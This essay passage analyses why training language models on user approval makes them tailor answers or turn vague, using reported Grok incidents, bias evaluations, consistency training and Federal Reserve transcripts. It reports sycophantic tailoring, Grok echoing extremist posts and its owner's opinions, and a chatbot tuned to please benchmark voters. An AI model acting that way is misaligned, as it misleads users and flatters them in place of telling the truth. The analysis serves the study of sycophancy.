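Ordinary bad luck mostly adds noise to users' verdicts. Suppose one remedy works for 80% of people and another for 60%, and users approve of whatever worked for them. If we compare one user of each, the better remedy wins 32% of the time, the worse one wins 12%, and they tie the rest of the time. A developer relying on a few such comparisons would often pick the wrong remedy, but over thousands of users the better one would come out ahead.

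More ratings don't help when the loss is rare and large. Suppose insurance costs £100 and covers a 1% chance of losing £20,000. Going without it costs £200 on average, so buying it is good advice. But 99 buyers in 100 will never make a claim, and if they judge the advice by whether the policy paid off, they'll regret the £100. Advice to skip the insurance would please 99 users in 100. Training on these verdicts would teach the model to recommend going without, and collecting more of them would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

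Asking users what they gained or lost, instead of whether they were satisfied, would correct the calculation if the sample included enough users who had large losses. With 71 follow-ups, as in the BITE pilot, there would be a 49% chance of finding no large losses. Bad luck can also affect many users at once, as in a stock market crash, after which they may blame every model that recommended shares, including those that explained the risk properly.

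A late prompt could instead ask whether the advice was reasonable given what was known at the time. BITE makes this a little easier by showing users the original answer again. But people who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether their participants' revised ratings reflect better judgement, changed expectations or this hindsight bias.

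### What developers say about longer-term signals

After the GPT-4o episode in 2025, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Researchers at other companies have since made similar proposals, though not as company policy. Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, wrote *Who's in Charge?* with two researchers from outside the company. The paper calls for research into training on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction, and suggests that assistants could check in with users from time to time.

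In the position paper *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Google researchers, go further and call for preference datasets that cover longer periods. They also want rewards or limits based on how people change as they keep using a chatbot, for example whether they lose skills or become dependent on it. They claim that existing reinforcement learning for language models considers only immediate preferences. This slightly overstates the case, since hindsight simulation already exists, but it fits most documented practice. The paper reports no training experiment.

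Measuring long-term satisfaction still relies on the user's opinion, and someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory may stay satisfied for years. Measuring isolation or lost money could reveal harm that the user doesn't recognise. But then the developer has to decide what counts as doing well, and Sharma and colleagues argue that people should discover their own values instead of having an assistant supply them. This conflict is less severe for factual beliefs, because the developer can check whether the claim is true.

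Measuring people's lives also raises the privacy problem again, on a larger scale. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users can reveal more in free conversation than they agreed to share, and that a model's guesses about someone's mental state from their messages need careful validation. They also point out that private companies own most of the naturally occurring records of long-term use. An outside group testing whether late ratings produce a more honest model would have to recruit its own users and keep them for months.

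## Publishing answers and comparing them across audiences

Users see only the answer they got, whether they rate it right away or later. Alice can't tell whether the model recommended Lisbon because that was what she wanted to hear, since she doesn't know what it told people who expected Lisbon to be expensive. If developers published the model's answers, someone could compare what different audiences were told, but publication would also create pressure to please a larger audience.

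A developer can publish four different things:

- single answers, such as a chatbot's public replies on a social network
- paired answers, where a tester puts the same question to the model as different kinds of user and shows the replies side by side
- the rules the model is meant to follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation)
- delayed answers, which the developer releases only once the results are known

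Only answers published after a delay come with their consequences. The other kinds of publication add only action transparency (people see the answer but not its consequences), which makes the adviser in Prat's model conform.

### One answer for 100 readers

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot the same political question, and 60 hold opinion A while 40 hold opinion B. In private, the chatbot can tell each person what they already think, and all 100 approve. In public, it has to give everyone the same answer. An answer supporting A pleases 60 people and one supporting B pleases 40, but a vague answer about the merits of both sides pleases 70. Training on approval therefore teaches the model to tailor its answers to each person when they are private and to be vague when they are public.

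Publication has stopped the tailoring, but it hasn't made anyone better informed. If the evidence supports B, the 40 people who used to hear the right answer, though for the wrong reason, no longer hear it.

Suppose instead that answers stay private but outsiders sometimes compare them. Tailoring earns 30 more approvals than vagueness. If outsiders have a 10% chance of exposing it, the penalty has to exceed 300 approvals for tailoring to do worse than vagueness. The penalty represents the harm exposure does to the developer, such as lost users or a cancelled contract. With a 50% chance of exposure, a penalty above 60 is enough, so routine comparison can deter tailoring even when the penalty is too small for occasional comparison to do so.

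The risk of exposure also grows with each tailored answer. If the model tailors its answers to 20 such questions and outsiders have an independent 10% chance of catching each case, there is an 88% chance that they catch at least one. If a single scandal lost the developer about 680 approvals, the expected loss would cancel the 600 it had gained.

These numbers are invented, but people do seem to reward neutral answers. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in how language models discussed contentious topics. Prompting made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral versions. Those versions aren't necessarily more accurate, because an answer can seem neutral by weighing the evidence fairly or by leaving out everything that someone might dispute.

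### Grok's public replies

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. Its answers changed several times in 2025 after complaints, and Musk's complaints had the most influence.

When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns.

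Musk had also accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". PolitiFact recounts that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's public system prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (July 2025) reports that users then noticed a shift to the right. Grok told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

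The New York Times measured the shift by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*. By July 11, updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to the results quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Even an owner who wants a particular slant can't easily get it on every subject by rewriting the system prompt.

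On July 8, 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI blamed an outdated instruction that, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. Grok tailored these replies in public, so publicity clearly doesn't prevent tailoring, but it did help to end it quickly. xAI dated the faulty update to about 11 p.m. on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok's replies stopped the following evening, and xAI later removed the code and published the new prompt.

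A week later, xAI disclosed another problem in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When a user asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. It behaved like Prendergast's yes-man, with the company's owner as the boss.

xAI changed Grok's instructions in these episodes, so they aren't evidence about what ratings teach a model. They do show that the public and the person in charge can be different audiences. Users could catch Grok's mistakes because its replies were public, and in February 2025 they even discovered that someone had manipulated its answers about spreaders of misinformation so that it wouldn't name Musk. But only xAI could change the model, and it didn't need most readers to agree with the change.

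### Published rules and a government buyer

A published system prompt can reveal a slant that would be hard to prove from a handful of answers. Anyone could read that xAI had told Grok to distrust the media, and anyone with the old prompts can run a test like the one in the Times. But a system prompt only describes what the developer wants. xAI attributed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions to the model's own reasoning, which nobody could have predicted by reading its instructions.

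Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt and some of the character traits it rewards in reinforcement learning. In one trait, the model tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In another, it says it isn't its place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". Both should discourage the model from lecturing people. The second could also discourage it from correcting a factual mistake if the model applied it too broadly, although Anthropic separately asks Claude to stay accurate on every topic.

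The US government has also been part of the audience since 2025. That July, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors can be open about a model's ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December.

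This gives a developer a reason to write its rules down and test them. It also gives one customer unusual influence over what counts as neutral, and the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid. In the example with 100 readers, this is like making one reader's approval worth more than everybody else's. A developer might then move towards that reader's view and describe the result as neutral.

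A November 2025 Fortune article links Anthropic's publicity about its political neutrality to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing fits, but Anthropic says it has trained models on traits related to neutrality since early 2024 and has reported political bias for each new model since February 2025, before the administration's order. The campaign may have affected Anthropic's publicity more than how it trained Claude.

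### Testing both sides

OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A language model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
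- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI says that a model's objectivity should be "invariant to prompt slant", which is close to a ban on tailoring. Its models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and strongly liberal prompts affected them most. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

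OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political answers were biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rare slanted political questions are.

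Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair approaching one topic from opposing sides. The main score measures whether the model helps both sides equally well. Three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic warns that differences in the models' settings may have affected the comparison. Grok 4's high score doesn't contradict the Times, because a model can help both sides equally and still lean one way when someone asks for its own answer.

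Neither evaluation directly tests for tailoring, which would require asking the same question several times and changing only the apparent user. OpenAI's five versions of a topic are different questions, so good answers to them should differ. On immigration, one asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, and another asks about the biggest costs of an open border. Anthropic's prompts often ask for each side's best case, and good answers to those should differ too. A model could do well on both evaluations and still tell a left-wing driver that an electric car would save them money and a right-wing driver with the same mileage that it wouldn't.

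The evaluations can also reward vagueness. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A developer who trained a model against such a grader would get more vague answers like the one in the example with 100 readers.

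Both companies used their own models as the main grader, including for their own products. Anthropic checked its grader more thoroughly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. This suggests that Anthropic's grader didn't simply favour Claude, though two models can also agree because they share a bias. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test. Developers can also train on them, and a high score would then be weaker evidence of how a model answers other questions.

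It isn't clear that publishing these results changed any model. GPT-5 improved before OpenAI published its evaluation, and OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions months of feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. The improvement may be partly due to those groups, the government or OpenAI's own aims.

Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena publish a ranking of models, but each voter compares only two answers to their own prompt. A model that agreed with everyone could win every vote without anybody noticing that its answers conflicted. Chatbot Arena's voters also strongly favoured answers that validated users who were wrong about moral or personal matters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, which came second in the ranking. The version Meta released placed far lower. The public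 ranking had given Meta a reason to tune its entry to please voters.

### Training a model to answer everyone alike

A developer can also train a model to ignore who is asking. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two ways of doing this. The simpler one works on the model's answers:

1. Take a question with no opinion in it and record the model's answer.
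2. Add a cue to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Fine-tune the model to give its recorded answer to the question with the cue.

The other method trains the model to keep its internal activity on the question the same whether or not the cue is there. Neither method needs a rater or an outcome, so a developer could use either on questions that no later event will settle.

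In the tests, a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, resisted the suggestion 49% of the time before training on internal activity and 64% afterward. Both methods also reduced sycophancy in larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and training on answers did so without lowering scores on a general knowledge test. For comparison, Irpan and colleagues used DPO to train models to prefer the answer they gave without the suggestion over the one they gave with it. DPO worked extremely well on the smallest model but was the least effective method on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

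The main weakness is that the model learns from its own answers, including its mistakes. Suppose ordinary preference training has taught a model to give the majority's view, A, whenever it knows nothing about the user. Consistency training then teaches it to give A to everybody, including the 40 people who hold B. The model stops tailoring its answers but still conforms to the majority, even if A is wrong. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method can make a model "consistently *unsafe*". To avoid this, they kept only prompts on which the model already behaved safely. A developer could similarly filter out wrong answers, but only on questions the developer can answer correctly.

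The model might also learn to ignore users who are right. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own, and users know the answers to half of the other 20. It would get 90 right if it accepted only correct suggestions, but 80 if it ignored them all. The training prompts contained only wrong suggestions, so training didn't reward the model for telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Similar training against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests that looked dangerous.

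### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

A change at the US central bank shows how publication affects human advisers. Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings.

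Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". To see what happened, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) analysed the speech of 19 members from 1989 to 1997 in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. Members first discussed the economy, which they had prepared for, and then policy, after hearing Greenspan's proposal. The researchers compared newer members with colleagues who had about 20 more years of experience at the Fed, because newcomers have more of a reputation to build.

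| Change in newer members compared with veterans | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Overlap with colleagues' topics | 1% to 7% lower | Up to 5.5% higher, clear on one measure of three |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

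The percentages are relative to the average before publication. After publication, newer members came with more data and raised a wider range of subjects, then asked fewer questions and went along with the chairman more. Hansen and colleagues call the benefit "discipline" and the drawback "conformity".

To compare discipline with conformity, the researchers measured how often a member's topics turned up later in what colleagues said. After the change, newer members had more influence on their colleagues, including Greenspan, whose topics at the next meeting followed theirs 2% to 12% more, depending on the measure. The researchers conclude that the gain from discipline was at least as large as the loss from conformity. They found almost no effects when they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, which makes it less likely that newcomers were already moving in this direction.

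The evidence for conformity is weaker than the evidence for better preparation. The figure for dissent comes from a statistical model that predicts disagreement from the topics a member raised. When the researchers used the disagreements members actually voiced, the effect was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. Influence is only a rough measure of quality, since colleagues can take up a bad idea. The study doesn't test whether the committee set better interest rates.

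The benefit may not carry over to chatbots. Newer members seem to have studied more between meetings because outsiders would eventually read what they said. Publishing a language model's replies doesn't make it prepare harder. Its developer might, for example, test it more carefully before release, and xAI's quick repairs to Grok suggest that embarrassment can motivate a company. But training on public approval can directly teach the model to conform.

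### Publishing answers with their results

The Fed publishes transcripts five years after each meeting, when readers can see what happened to inflation and jobs, so its policy is also a real case of delayed publication. The delay evidently didn't remove the pressure to conform, probably in part because Greenspan was in the room and heard everything immediately. The study compared delayed publication with supposed secrecy, not with immediate publication, so we can't tell from it whether immediate publication would have been worse.

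Prat's advice to reveal actions only together with their results is easiest to apply to forecasts. Suppose the 100 readers disagree about something that will be settled within a year, and the model's evidence makes B 80% likely. Once the result is known, everyone approves of an answer that proved right and nobody approves of one that proved wrong, while the vague answer still pleases 70:

| Public answer | Approvals if readers judge immediately | Expected approvals if readers judge with the result |
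|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 80 |
| Vague | 70 | 70 |

Delaying ratings until readers know the results makes the honest answer the most popular one. If readers learned only some of the results, they would need to learn at least 75% of them for B to be rated as highly as the vague answer. If the evidence made B only 65% likely, the vague answer would still be rated higher even if readers knew every result. To prevent this, readers would have to mark vague answers down as unhelpful, or the developer would have to ask for a probability and score that.

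Even when publication is delayed, the user who asked for the answer still sees it right away. If the developer keeps training on that user's immediate rating, the model still learns to please them, whatever the public reads a year later. To prevent this, the developer has to use the later verdicts in training, but there won't be any for moral questions.

The developer also mustn't choose which answers to release. If it published only the forecasts that came true, even a model that guessed at random would look infallible. To prevent this, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of every answer on the day the model gives it. The fingerprint hides the text, but outsiders can use it later to check that no answer has been changed or dropped. If the record included the model's answers to users on both sides of an issue who asked the same question, readers would eventually learn whether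 it had told the two sides different things, and which side it had misled.
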